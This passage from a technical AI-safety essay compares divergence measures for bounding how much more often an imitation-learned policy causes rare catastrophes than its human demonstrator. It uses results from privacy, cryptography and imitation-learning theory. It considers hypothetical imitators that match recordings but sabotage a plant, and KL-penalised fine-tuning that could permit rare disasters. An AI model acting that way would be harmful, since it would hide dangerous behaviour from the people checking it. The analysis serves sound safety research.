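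The mixture has the same form as a Bayesian imitator, the kind that Cohen and colleagues analyse. This imitator averages the predictions of many candidate models of the demonstrator, weighting each by how well it has explained the recordings so far. Suppose that 99% of the weight is on the true policy and 1% is on a candidate that matches it in every recorded situation but would sabotage the plant in the next one. The imitator's distribution over future trajectories is then exactly 0.99D + 0.01C. The recordings can't reduce the 1%, because both candidates predict them equally well. A limit on forward KL doesn't determine whether realistic training would leave that much weight on such a candidate.

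### A factor and a fixed error together

Privacy researchers use a more general form of these bounds. *Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Software adds random noise to each result, and the standard compares the distribution of results from two databases that differ in a single record. *Differential Privacy* (2014) gives the usual definition. With the imitator in place of one database and the demonstrator in place of the other, it requires that for every event

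$$p\le e^{a}q+\delta$$

Here eᵃ is a factor and δ is a fixed error. (Privacy researchers write ε for a.) Setting a = 0 gives the total variation bound, and setting δ = 0 gives a likelihood-ratio bound. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the definition as an interpolation between the two.

A pair of distributions satisfies the condition for many combinations of a and δ. For a given factor γ = eᵃ, the smallest δ that works is

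$$\delta(\gamma)=\max_A\left[I(A)-\gamma D(A)\right]$$

Sason calls this the E-gamma divergence. It is also called the "hockey-stick divergence" because, as *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) explains, the function that defines it is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) shows how to build any f-divergence, including KL and squared Hellinger distance, from hockey-stick divergences with different values of γ. The hockey-stick divergences at every γ together therefore hold more information than total variation, KL or Hellinger distance alone.

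A Hellinger guarantee can be converted into this form. Since 2h√q ≤ q + h², we get p ≤ 2q + 2h² for every event. Allowing a factor of two removes the square root that made Le Cam's inequality so loose.

For the mixture, allowing a factor reduces δ very little unless the factor is in the millions. If the mixture's disasters have the same relative proportions as the demonstrator's rare ones, δ is 0.01 with a factor of 1, 0.009999 with a factor of 1,000, 0.009 with a million and 0.005 with five million. It reaches zero only when the factor is ten million, which is p/q.

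### Why privacy researchers insist on a tiny δ

Suppose an agency has records on n people and publishes one of them, chosen at random, in full. Changing one person's record changes what the agency publishes with probability 1/n, so this procedure satisfies the definition with a = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone's record. For this reason, Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn against a δ of about 1/n, and *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the common rule of thumb that δ should be smaller than 1/n.

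The same reasoning applies with episodes in place of people. With a billion episodes a year, δ = 10⁻⁹ allows one extra catastrophe a year on average, so a safety case needs a δ well below that. A δ of 0.01 is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹, although it sounds like a respectable imitation error. It would also be unacceptable in a privacy guarantee covering a billion records.

A single δ can also describe very different failures. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) contrasts two mechanisms with the same δ. In one, larger privacy losses are progressively less likely, while the other reveals the secret completely with probability δ. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls the second kind a catastrophic failure and gives the example of a program that reports a quantile, such as a median, by picking at random from the actual values in the dataset. With Gaussian noise, by contrast,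 an attacker can become nearly but never completely certain of somebody's data.

According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, most privacy mechanisms in use cannot have an infinite privacy loss, so the catastrophic reading of δ doesn't apply to them. This is a good defence of Gaussian noise, because engineers choose the noise and know its distribution exactly. But the distribution of an imitator's errors comes out of training, so calling its failures gradual requires evidence beyond the distance itself.

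*Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) points out that δ is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability of failure, so the common description of δ as the probability that something goes wrong is misleading. In the mixture, δ is 0.005 at a factor of five million, but the imitator has a 1% chance of producing a trajectory that it makes more than five million times as likely as the demonstrator does.

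### The running example

The table applies each bound to q = 10⁻⁹, a guaranteed error of 0.01 per episode and a billion episodes a year. The demonstrator would then cause one catastrophe a year on average, and the last column gives the largest error that would guarantee an average of at most ten. That error is about five to nine times q with the bounds suited to rare events, but roughly ten million times smaller than q with Pinsker's or Le Cam's inequality. Converting with either inequality could therefore make an already difficult requirement look impossible to meet.

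| Guarantee | Bound on p | Limit on p at an error of 0.01 | Expected catastrophes a year, at most | Error needed for at most ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ε | q + ε | 0.0100 | 10.0 million | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Forward KL, K nats | about 1 − e⁻ᴷ (two-outcome inequality) | 0.00995 | 9.95 million | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Forward KL by Pinsker | q + √(K/2) | 0.0707 | 70.7 million | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
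| Squared Hellinger h² | (√q + h)² | 0.0100 | 10.0 million | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Squared Hellinger by Le Cam | q + √(h²(1 − h²/4)) | 0.0999 | 99.9 million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Factor of 2 plus δ | 2q + δ | 0.0100 | 10.0 million | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

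## Bounds that shrink with the human rate: reverse KL and Rényi divergence

Bounds on reverse KL and on Rényi divergences of order above 1 can exclude the imitator that sabotages the plant in one episode out of a hundred. They limit the imitator rate p to a value that falls as the human rate q falls, though in some cases very slowly.

### Reverse KL

Let K now be the guaranteed limit on reverse KL, KL(I‖D). Merging all trajectories into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives

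$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;K$$

This is the forward inequality with p and q swapped. The logarithm of the ratio now has a weight of p instead of q, so the first term no longer vanishes when q goes to zero. When p and q are both small, the second term is close to −p, and the condition becomes roughly

$$p\left(\ln\frac{p}{q}-1\right)\le K$$

With K = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, the largest p that satisfies the reverse KL bound is 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. That is about a twelfth of the limit from forward KL, but it still permits 795,000 catastrophes a year where the demonstrator would cause one. An imitator reaches this limit by raising the share of catastrophic episodes from 10⁻⁹ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ while keeping the relative frequencies of episodes the same within the catastrophic and non-catastrophic groups, so K alone cannot give a lower limit.

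A safer demonstrator lowers the limit on p surprisingly little. If q drops a thousandfold to 10⁻¹², the limit drops by a third, to 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. It is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ at q = 10⁻¹⁸ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For tiny q the limit is close to K/ln(1/q), which falls slowly because ln(1/q) grows slowly as q shrinks.

If reverse KL is finite and q is exactly zero, p must be zero too. This is of limited use because neural networks normally give every available action some positive probability. A network imitating a person who never takes some available action therefore has infinite reverse KL, and no finite bound on reverse KL can hold for it.

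Reverse KL also loses most of its advantage at the error levels needed for safety. To keep the expected number of catastrophes at ten a year, K must be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, only about twice the 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ that forward KL requires. The limit is this low because an imitator ten times as dangerous as its demonstrator has a log ratio of only 2.3 on the catastrophe, and reverse KL multiplies that by a probability of 10⁻⁸.

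### How much KL makes a catastrophe certain

Suppose we watch the demonstrator for an enormous number of episodes and throw away every episode without a catastrophe. An imitator that draws its behaviour from the remaining episodes causes a catastrophe every time. This is the demonstrator's distribution conditioned on the event. Each remaining trajectory is 1/q times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, so the log ratio is ln(1/q) in every episode, and so is its average:

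$$\mathrm{KL}(I\|D)=\ln\frac1q$$

Setting p = 1 in the two-outcome inequality shows that an imitator needs a reverse KL of at least ln(1/q) to make the catastrophe certain, which is 20.7 nats for q = 10⁻⁹. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) derives the same threshold for any approximate model of a random system. Its upper bound on a rare event's probability is informative only while the reverse KL is below ln(1/q).

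Over 1,000 steps, 20.7 nats is an average of 0.021 nats per step. When developers tune a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the penalty is usually a reverse KL, with the tuned system's distribution first and the predictive base policy in the demonstrator's place. Developers can compute the probabilities that both policies assign, so they can estimate the penalty by sampling from the tuned system. If they tolerate 0.021 nats per step, the penalty alone would not stop the tuned system from causing, in every episode, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a billion episodes. Whether the tuned system would cause it depends on what the reward favours.

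The threshold is the same for Rényi divergence of every order. The conditioned imitator has the same ratio, 1/q, on everything it does, so it doesn't matter how each order averages the ratio. Below the threshold, the orders differ in how much probability of catastrophic actions they allow.

### Rényi divergence, chi-squared and likelihood ratios

Let r be the guaranteed limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, with the imitator's distribution first and α greater than 1. The data-processing inequality holds here too, so merging gives

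$$p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}+(1-p)^{\alpha}(1-q)^{1-\alpha}\;\le\;e^{(\alpha-1)r}$$

The second term is positive, so we can drop it. Multiplying both sides by q to the power α − 1 and taking the α-th root then gives

$$p\le\left(q\,e^{r}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 1/2 at order 2, 0.9 at order 10, and approaches 1 as the order grows. So if the human rate q is 10⁻⁹, a guarantee of order 2 gives a limit near 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a guarantee of order 10 gives a limit within a factor of ten of q.

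This short formula is wasteful when r is small, because the term we dropped is close to 1 and the right-hand side is only slightly above 1. At order 2 there is a neat way to keep it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the sum of (I(τ) − D(τ))²/D(τ) over all trajectories, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²). Merging the trajectories leaves (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ χ², and therefore

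$$p\le q+\sqrt{\chi^2 q}$$

For χ² = 0.01 the limit is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of what the short formula gives. The imitator can still be about 3,200 times as likely as the demonstrator to cause a catastrophe, and this factor grows as q shrinks. Dupuis and colleagues find the same square root when they apply the Cramér–Rao bound to the sensitivity of a rare event's probability to a model's parameters, and they call the result "rather useless".

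At infinite order the guarantee is a likelihood-ratio bound with a factor of eʳ. Adding up the catastrophic trajectories gives

$$p\le e^{r}q$$

which is 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ in the running example. The table compares the orders for an error of 0.01.

| Order | Short formula | Full two-outcome inequality | Expected catastrophes a year, at most | Error that allows at most ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
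| 1 (reverse KL) | 1 (vacuous) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 795,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 29,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.6 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 | 0.27 |
| Infinite | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 | 2.3 |

The last column rises from less than a ten-millionth at order 2 to more than a hundredth at order 8. A catastrophe contributes p(p/q)^(α−1) to the sum inside the divergence. For an imitator ten times as likely as its demonstrator to cause a catastrophe, that contribution is 10⁻⁷ at order 2 and 0.1 at order 8. Low orders miss such an imitator, as total variation does, because its catastrophes are so rare that they barely change either measure.

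A bound on the likelihood ratio can limit catastrophes even when the imitation is poor. Suppose the imitator makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely as the demonstrator does. The total variation distance between them can still be as high as 0.9, which would let the best possible judge identify the source of a single episode 95% of the time. But if the demonstrator causes one catastrophe a year on average, the imitator causes at most ten.

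### Where probability theory uses these bounds

Engineers often use an approximate model to estimate the chance of a rare failure, such as an overflowing buffer in a computer network. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derived the short Rényi formula above for this problem, with the approximate model in place of the demonstrator and the real system in place of the imitator. They note that a similar method based on KL works well for ordinary probabilities but not for rare ones.

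If a system runs for many time slots and each slot adds a little to both the model error and the rarity of the failure, K and ln(1/q) grow together and their ratio stays constant. Suppose the model puts the chance of an overflow at e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the reverse KL over the whole run is 1 nat. The KL limit on the true chance is then about 1%. With twice as many slots, the model's figure falls to e⁻²⁰⁰, but the limit is still about 1%. A calculation in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound* (Atar and Merhav, 2014) implies that if the model error consists of small independent errors of the same size in every slot, the Rényi divergence of order α is about α times the KL. For the original run, order 10 then gives a limit of about e⁻⁸¹.

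An example with bell curves shows how accurate the method can be. Suppose a car's sideways position on a narrow bridge follows a bell curve, and the car crashes if it is more than six standard deviations to the right of where the driver aims. The driver's crash rate is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. An imitator steers with the same spread but aims a tenth of a standard deviation further right, which raises its crash rate to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. The total variation between the two is 0.04, so the additive bound only limits the imitator's crash rate to about 4%. For two bell curves with the same spread, the Rényi divergence of order α is α/2 times the squared shift in standard deviations, or 0.005α here. Setting α = 64 gives an upper bound of 1.87 × 10⁻⁹ on the imitator's crash rate, within 3% of the true value.

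The likelihood-ratio bound is uninformative in this example because the ratio between the two curves grows without limit towards the right. For a given pair of distributions, raising the order increases the divergence but improves the exponent in the formula, so the best order is often finite. Dupuis and colleagues therefore minimize the bound over the order, and describe the infinite-order bound as much cruder than the minimized one. The table makes the infinite-order bound look better because it holds the error fixed at 0.01, which is a far stronger guarantee at infinite order and harder to prove.

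*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies how heavy the tail of insurance claims could be if the true distribution lies within a given distance of a fitted one. If the KL divergence is at most K, the worst-case probability of a huge claim falls only as K/ln(1/q), where q is its probability under the fitted distribution. It falls as the square root of q under a limit on chi-squared, and as q to the power (α − 1)/α under a limit on Rényi divergence, as in the formulas above. Under a limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, it does not fall to zero.

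They applied this to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from the 1980s. In the fitted model, a claim ten times as large is about 107 times as rare. In their worst case, which used a close relative of Rényi divergence with order 2.86, it is only about 21 times as rare. The worst-case curve was barely more pessimistic than the ordinary confidence interval, partly because they chose the order to match the pessimistic end of that interval. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) similarly recommends neighbourhoods defined by Rényi divergence when the uncertainty concerns the tail of a distribution.

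### Why cryptographers gave up total variation

BLISS is a digital signature scheme whose security rests on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. The signer draws random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution using a stored table of probabilities. The security proof assumes the table is exact, but a real device rounds each entry. The exact signer corresponds to the demonstrator, the rounded signer to the imitator, and a successful forgery to the rare event.

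With total variation, which cryptographers call statistical distance, the rounding error must be smaller than the smallest forgery probability the proof has to handle. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2018) uses Rényi divergence instead. Each time the signer consults the table, rounding to b binary digits changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1 + 2⁻ᵇ. After N lookups, a forgery is at most (1 + 2⁻ᵇ)ᴺ times as likely. Keeping that factor below 2 takes only slightly more than log₂N digits, however rare the forgery is.

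For the version of BLISS with the strongest security target, the total variation analysis needs 192 binary digits per table entry, and an earlier analysis based on KL needs 97. The likelihood-ratio analysis needs 57 if an attacker sees 2⁴² signatures and 79 if the attacker sees 2⁶⁴. This reduces the table from 4,032 bits under the total variation analysis to 1,197 or 1,659 bits, respectively. With a weaker security target and 2⁶⁴ signatures, the KL analysis needs fewer digits than the likelihood-ratio analysis, 65 compared with 79.

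The change helps less with encryption, where an attacker tries to tell two kinds of message apart and succeeds by doing slightly better than chance. Security requires the difference between two probabilities to be small, though the probabilities themselves need not be, and a bound on ratios does little to limit that difference. Bai and colleagues find a way around this only for problems with a special property.

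The cryptographic argument is easy because an engineer knows both the exact table and the rounded one, and can compute the largest ratio between them. In imitation learning, a developer cannot compute this ratio because they do not know how likely a person is to take each action, least of all the actions the person almost never takes. Some designs, covered in a later section, cap the likelihood ratio by construction.

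### Three conventions for the same divergence

A published Rényi divergence may need converting before it goes into these formulas. The definition used here has a factor of 1/(α − 1) in front of the logarithm. Atar and co-authors and Dupuis and colleagues use 1/(α(α − 1)), so their value is smaller by a factor of α. Cryptographers usually leave out the logarithm, so two identical distributions have a divergence of 1 instead of 0. *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) and Bai and colleagues both use this definition.

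For the amber-light example in the first section, the order-2 divergence is 0.105 in the convention used here, 0.053 in Atar's and 1.11 in the cryptographers' convention. The difference between the first two matters most at high orders. If someone quotes an order-100 divergence of 0.1 in Atar's convention, r is 10 and the limit on p is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Mistaking 0.1 for r would give a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

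### The "Preserving Unlikeliness" theorem

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks with the human rate for an actual learning algorithm. They assume realizability and a fair environment, but they don't require the environment to reset or limit how bad a catastrophe can be. The imitator keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

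Suppose that the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading candidates. The lowest probability on the list is then no higher than the true one, so the imitator never takes an action on its own with more probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator also acts directly with the left-over probability, θ. Adding the two gives, at each step,

$$\Pr(\text{action under the imitator})\le(1+\theta)\,\Pr(\text{action under the demonstrator})$$

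This bounds the likelihood ratio for one step, and the factors from each step multiply along a trajectory. If θ were below 1/100,000 at each of 1,000 steps, regardless of what happened in the episode, the combined factor would be 1.01 and the imitator rate would be at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, as in the last row of the table.

The theorem has to work with much less than that. What Cohen and colleagues can prove about θ is that its cubes, summed over the imitator's whole lifetime, have an expected total of at most

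$$s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\beta^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and w is the weight the imitator initially gives to the true policy. The parameter β, which the paper calls α, sets how small a candidate's weight can be before the imitator stops treating it as a leading one. If the cubes of t numbers add up to s, the numbers themselves add up to at most t^(2/3)s^(1/3). The logarithm of the combined factor is at most the sum of the θ's, so the reverse KL over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), and its average per step goes to zero.

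That is a strong result for a learner in a world without resets, but the constants are huge. With two actions, w = 0.1 and β = 0.01, s is 5.04 × 10⁸, and the KL theorem allows a divergence of 983 nats after one step and about 98,000 nats after 1,000 steps. A divergence of 20.7 nats is enough to make an event with q = 10⁻⁹ certain.

Bounding the probability of a particular catastrophe takes more work. The limit on θ holds on average, and the catastrophe might happen only in the unlucky histories where the imitator asks for help far more than usual. Given that an event of probability p has happened, the expected sum of cubes could be as large as s/p. Cohen and colleagues insert this into the argument and solve for p. If the true policy stays among the leading candidates, the result is

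$$p\le\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^{2}s}{27q}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3q^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

For extremely small q, this behaves like t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/q), a polylogarithmic rate. It drops below 1 only when ln(1/q) exceeds roughly the cube root of t²s. With the numbers above and a single step, that cube root is 796, so the theorem is vacuous unless the human rate is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁴⁶. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the human rate must be below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶¹.

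The theorem gives no guarantee if the true policy drops off the list of leading candidates. The chance of this is at most β/w, which we must add to the bound. Here β/w is 0.1, so even an event with a human rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would have a limit of 4% plus 10%. Reducing β shrinks the added term but increases s. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, β/w would fall to 10⁻⁹, but the theorem would be informative only for human rates with about 35 billion zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording the demonstrator for a while before the imitator starts, which can raise w. But even with w = 1 and β = 0.01, the one-step threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸¹.

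Much of this weakness comes from the proof technique. Since θ cannot exceed 1, the factor per step cannot exceed 2, so the same argument gives p ≤ 2q + β/w for a single step. Doubling at each of 1,000 steps gives a factor of about 10³⁰¹, which is useless at q = 10⁻⁹ but still far better than the theorem. With these constants, the theorem gives an informative bound at higher human rates than the doubling argument does only after about 1.5 billion steps. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on their parameter unfortunate and say they do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

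Their own simulation suggests that a tighter bound may be possible. An imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent, with β = 10⁻¹⁴. If every candidate starts with the same weight, the chance of losing the true policy is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Because a probability's cube is never larger than the probability itself, the expected sum of cubes over those steps must have been about 487 or less. But this average reflects typical histories, and the proof has to cover the rare ones in which a catastrophe occurs.

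The theorem's guarantee is therefore qualitative. For this learner, as long as the true policy stays among the leading candidates, the probability of any event, however harmful, goes to zero as the human rate goes to zero. If the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator has probability zero of doing it too. No bound on total variation, forward KL or Hellinger distance can guarantee that.

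## Extend a per-step error to a whole trajectory

The limits in the last two sections start from an error for a whole 1,000-step episode. Developers usually have an error for a single step, because the log loss scores one action at a time. Suppose that error is 10⁻⁵. For most distances, the per-step errors add up over the episode, but likelihood ratios multiply.

### Adding errors and multiplying ratios

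Start with total variation. Let ε_t be the total variation between the two policies' choices at step t, averaged over the histories that the demonstrator produces. Imagine the demonstrator and the imitator at work in two identical plants, with the same random events happening in both. As long as they have done the same things, they face the same situation, and we can match up their random choices so that they differ only as often as the total variation at that step requires. The two episodes come out identical unless the pair disagrees somewhere, so

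$$\mathrm{TV}(D,I)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

A per-step error of 10⁻⁵ sums to 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the figure in the running example. Over 100,000 steps it sums to 1, and the bound is vacuous. The bound is nearly tight, because an imitator that sabotages the plant with probability 10⁻⁵ at each step does so in about 1% of 1,000-step episodes and in 99.995% of million-step episodes.

The sum includes only the imitator's errors in situations the demonstrator encounters. The imitator's actions after its first disagreement with the demonstrator don't affect the bound, which already counts that episode as a possible catastrophe.

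For forward KL the rule is exact. When we divide D(τ) by I(τ), the environment's factors cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|I)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,\pi_I(\cdot\mid h_t,o_t)\big)\right]$$

Here π_D is the demonstrator's policy, π_I is the imitator's, and the average is over histories that the demonstrator produces. The per-step errors add up, so 10⁻⁵ nats per step becomes 0.01 nats over 1,000 steps. Reverse KL adds up the same way, but the average is over the imitator's histories. Recordings of the demonstrator don't cover those histories, so a developer can't estimate reverse KL from the recordings.

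Per-step limits on the squared Hellinger distance or a Rényi divergence also add up to a limit for the whole trajectory, if they hold in every situation and not just on average. Under the same condition, per-step limits on the likelihood ratio multiply. If the imitator is always at most 1.00001 times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, then any trajectory of T steps is at most 1.00001ᵀ times as likely under the imitator. That factor is about 1.01 for 1,000 steps and about 22,000 for a million.

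| Guarantee of 10⁻⁵ per step | Limit on p, 1,000 steps | Limit on p, a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | vacuous |
| Forward KL | 0.00995 | 0.99995 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.01 | vacuous |
| Reverse KL | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The table uses a human rate of 10⁻⁹ per episode in both columns. If the demonstrator's risk is constant per step, a million-step episode has a human rate of 10⁻⁶, and the likelihood-ratio limit rises to 2.2%, a weak but still informative bound.

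The bound depends on whether one converts between distances before or after summing over steps. With a forward KL of 10⁻⁵ nats per step, applying Pinsker's inequality at each step gives a total variation of up to 0.0022. Summing this over 1,000 steps gives 2.2, which is vacuous because total variation can't exceed 1. Summing the KL first and converting once at the end gives 0.00995.

### The square in Ross and Bagnell's bound

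*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), the best-known analysis of how imitation errors accumulate, seems to give a much worse answer. It proves a bound on an imitator's extra cost that grows with the square of the horizon.

In their setting the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε be the fraction of steps, along the demonstrator's own trajectories, at which the imitator would choose differently. Every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total over T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

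$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the chance of a first mistake. The imitator disagrees with the demonstrator with average probability ε per step, so it leaves the demonstrator's path at some point with probability at most Tε, or 0.01 in the running example. The other factor comes from the number of steps left after that mistake. Once off the path, the imitator may be in situations that no recording covers, and it can incur an extra cost of 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, out of a possible 1,000.

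Some tasks do behave like this. Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game with two buttons, marked 0 and 1. Each round shows a picture of a 0 or a 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. In later rounds, it is the one in the picture if the previous round's correct button was 0, and the other one if it was 1. A player who applies this rule to their own previous press is right every time until the first slip, then wrong every time until a second slip makes their answers right again. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for a task of this kind. For a slip rate of 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 rounds, it gives about five wrong answers on average, although 99% of games contain no slip. The average is five rather than ten because the first slip comes, on average, halfway through the game.

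For a catastrophe, the second factor of T disappears. If the cost is 1 at the step where the catastrophe first happens and 0 at every other step, the total cost of an episode is at most 1, J is the probability of a catastrophe, and leaving the path can add at most 1 to the cost. The result is p ≤ q + Tε, the same limit of 0.01 that adding up total variation gives. Anyone who reads T²ε as the probability of a catastrophe gets a limit of 10 in this example, and may wrongly conclude that a guarantee of 10⁻⁵ per step doesn't limit the risk over 1,000 steps.

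Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that is smaller when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the imitator takes one action and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the episode. Let u be the most that this single action can add to the total cost, in any situation the imitator reaches. Then the imitator's extra cost over a whole episode is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the *imitator's* situations. To train for a low error there, their algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation that came up, and retrains on all the answers so far.

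When a catastrophe is the only cost, u is the largest increase in its probability that one action can cause. If u were 0.001, the limit in the running example would be about 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.01. But u is a maximum over all available actions. A driver on a cliff road or a technician beside an emergency shutdown switch has an available action that would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so u is close to 1. The bound is most useful for errors such as drifting out of lane or dropping a cup, and it helps little with the rare catastrophic actions this calculation is meant for.

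### Horizon-free bounds for whole trajectories

So the bound for one event grows linearly with the horizon if the error per step stays the same. In 2024, Foster and colleagues measured the error on whole trajectories from the start and showed that, with log loss, the error per step need not stay the same as the horizon grows.

The log loss of a policy on one recorded trajectory is the sum of its losses on the separate actions. The environment's factors are identical for all candidate policies, so the candidate with the lowest log loss is also the one that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable. Each trajectory then counts as a single data point, however long it is. Suppose there are n recorded trajectories and N candidate policies, and the demonstrator's true policy is one of the N. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the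 Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result, with probability at least 1 − η the policy that training selects satisfies

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(D,I)\le\frac{2\ln(N/\eta)}{n}$$

The horizon T doesn't appear. A later section works out what the formula requires in demonstrations.

To prove the theorem, suppose a wrong candidate's trajectory distribution I is at squared Hellinger distance h² from the demonstrator's distribution D. Expanding the square in the definition of the distance shows that √(I(τ)/D(τ)) averages 1 − h²/2 over the demonstrator's trajectories. For n independent recordings, the product of these square roots averages (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). The wrong candidate can beat the true policy on log loss only if the product reaches 1. Since the product is non-negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by e^(−nh²/2). There are fewer than N wrong candidates,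 so the probability that any candidate at squared distance h² or more wins is at most N·e^(−nh²/2). Setting this bound equal to η and solving for h² gives the theorem.

In the driver example from the first section, the errors at each light add up over a trip, but each error shrinks in proportion to the number of lights because longer trips contain more data. Suppose every trip has T amber lights, and the driver stops at each with the same unknown probability. Estimating a probability from m observations typically gives a forward KL of about 1/(2m) nats. From 1,000 recorded trips with ten lights each, the learner has 10,000 observations, so the error is 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per light and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per trip. With 1,000 lights per trip, the learner has a million observations, so the error per light falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the total per trip is still 5 × 10⁻⁴.

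This depends on the learner estimating one probability for all the lights. If it estimated a separate probability for each of the 1,000 junctions, it would have only 1,000 observations for each, and the error per trip would be 0.5 nats. The corresponding term in the theorem is ln N, which grows in proportion to T when each step has its own set of candidate policies. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step avoids that growth.

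In experiments on simulated control tasks where the learner could represent the expert, Foster and colleagues found little dependence on the horizon, in agreement with the theorem.

### When the learner can't represent the demonstrator

The theorem needs realizability. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without it, the error from ordinary log loss can again grow with the horizon T. They construct cases in which some candidate policy lies within squared Hellinger distance ε² of the demonstrator, yet training on log loss selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant cap.

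Training on log loss can favor the policy with the weaker limit on catastrophes. Suppose a learner can represent only two policies. Policy A copies the demonstrator exactly, except in an odd situation that comes up at the start of one episode in 100,000, after which it acts quite differently and loses 2 nats at every step. Policy B is slightly off everywhere, by 10⁻⁵ nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, A's forward KL is 2,000 nats times 10⁻⁵, or 0.02, and B's is 0.01, so training on log loss chooses B. But A differs from the demonstrator in only one episode in 100,000, so its catastrophe rate can't exceed the human rate by more than 10⁻⁵. For B, the forward KL only gives a limit of 0.01. With episodes of 100 steps, log loss would still choose B, but the gap between the limits would be about ten times smaller.

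Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better training method could avoid this. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has an error of order T times that of the best available policy. The ρ-estimator reduces this factor to a constant, but it requires an optimization that is impractical at scale. For a simple family of language-like models, they prove that under a standard cryptographic assumption the factor grows with the horizon for every efficient algorithm. However, plain log loss does not amplify the error if the best candidate is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, which is a stricter requirement than closeness in Hellinger distance.

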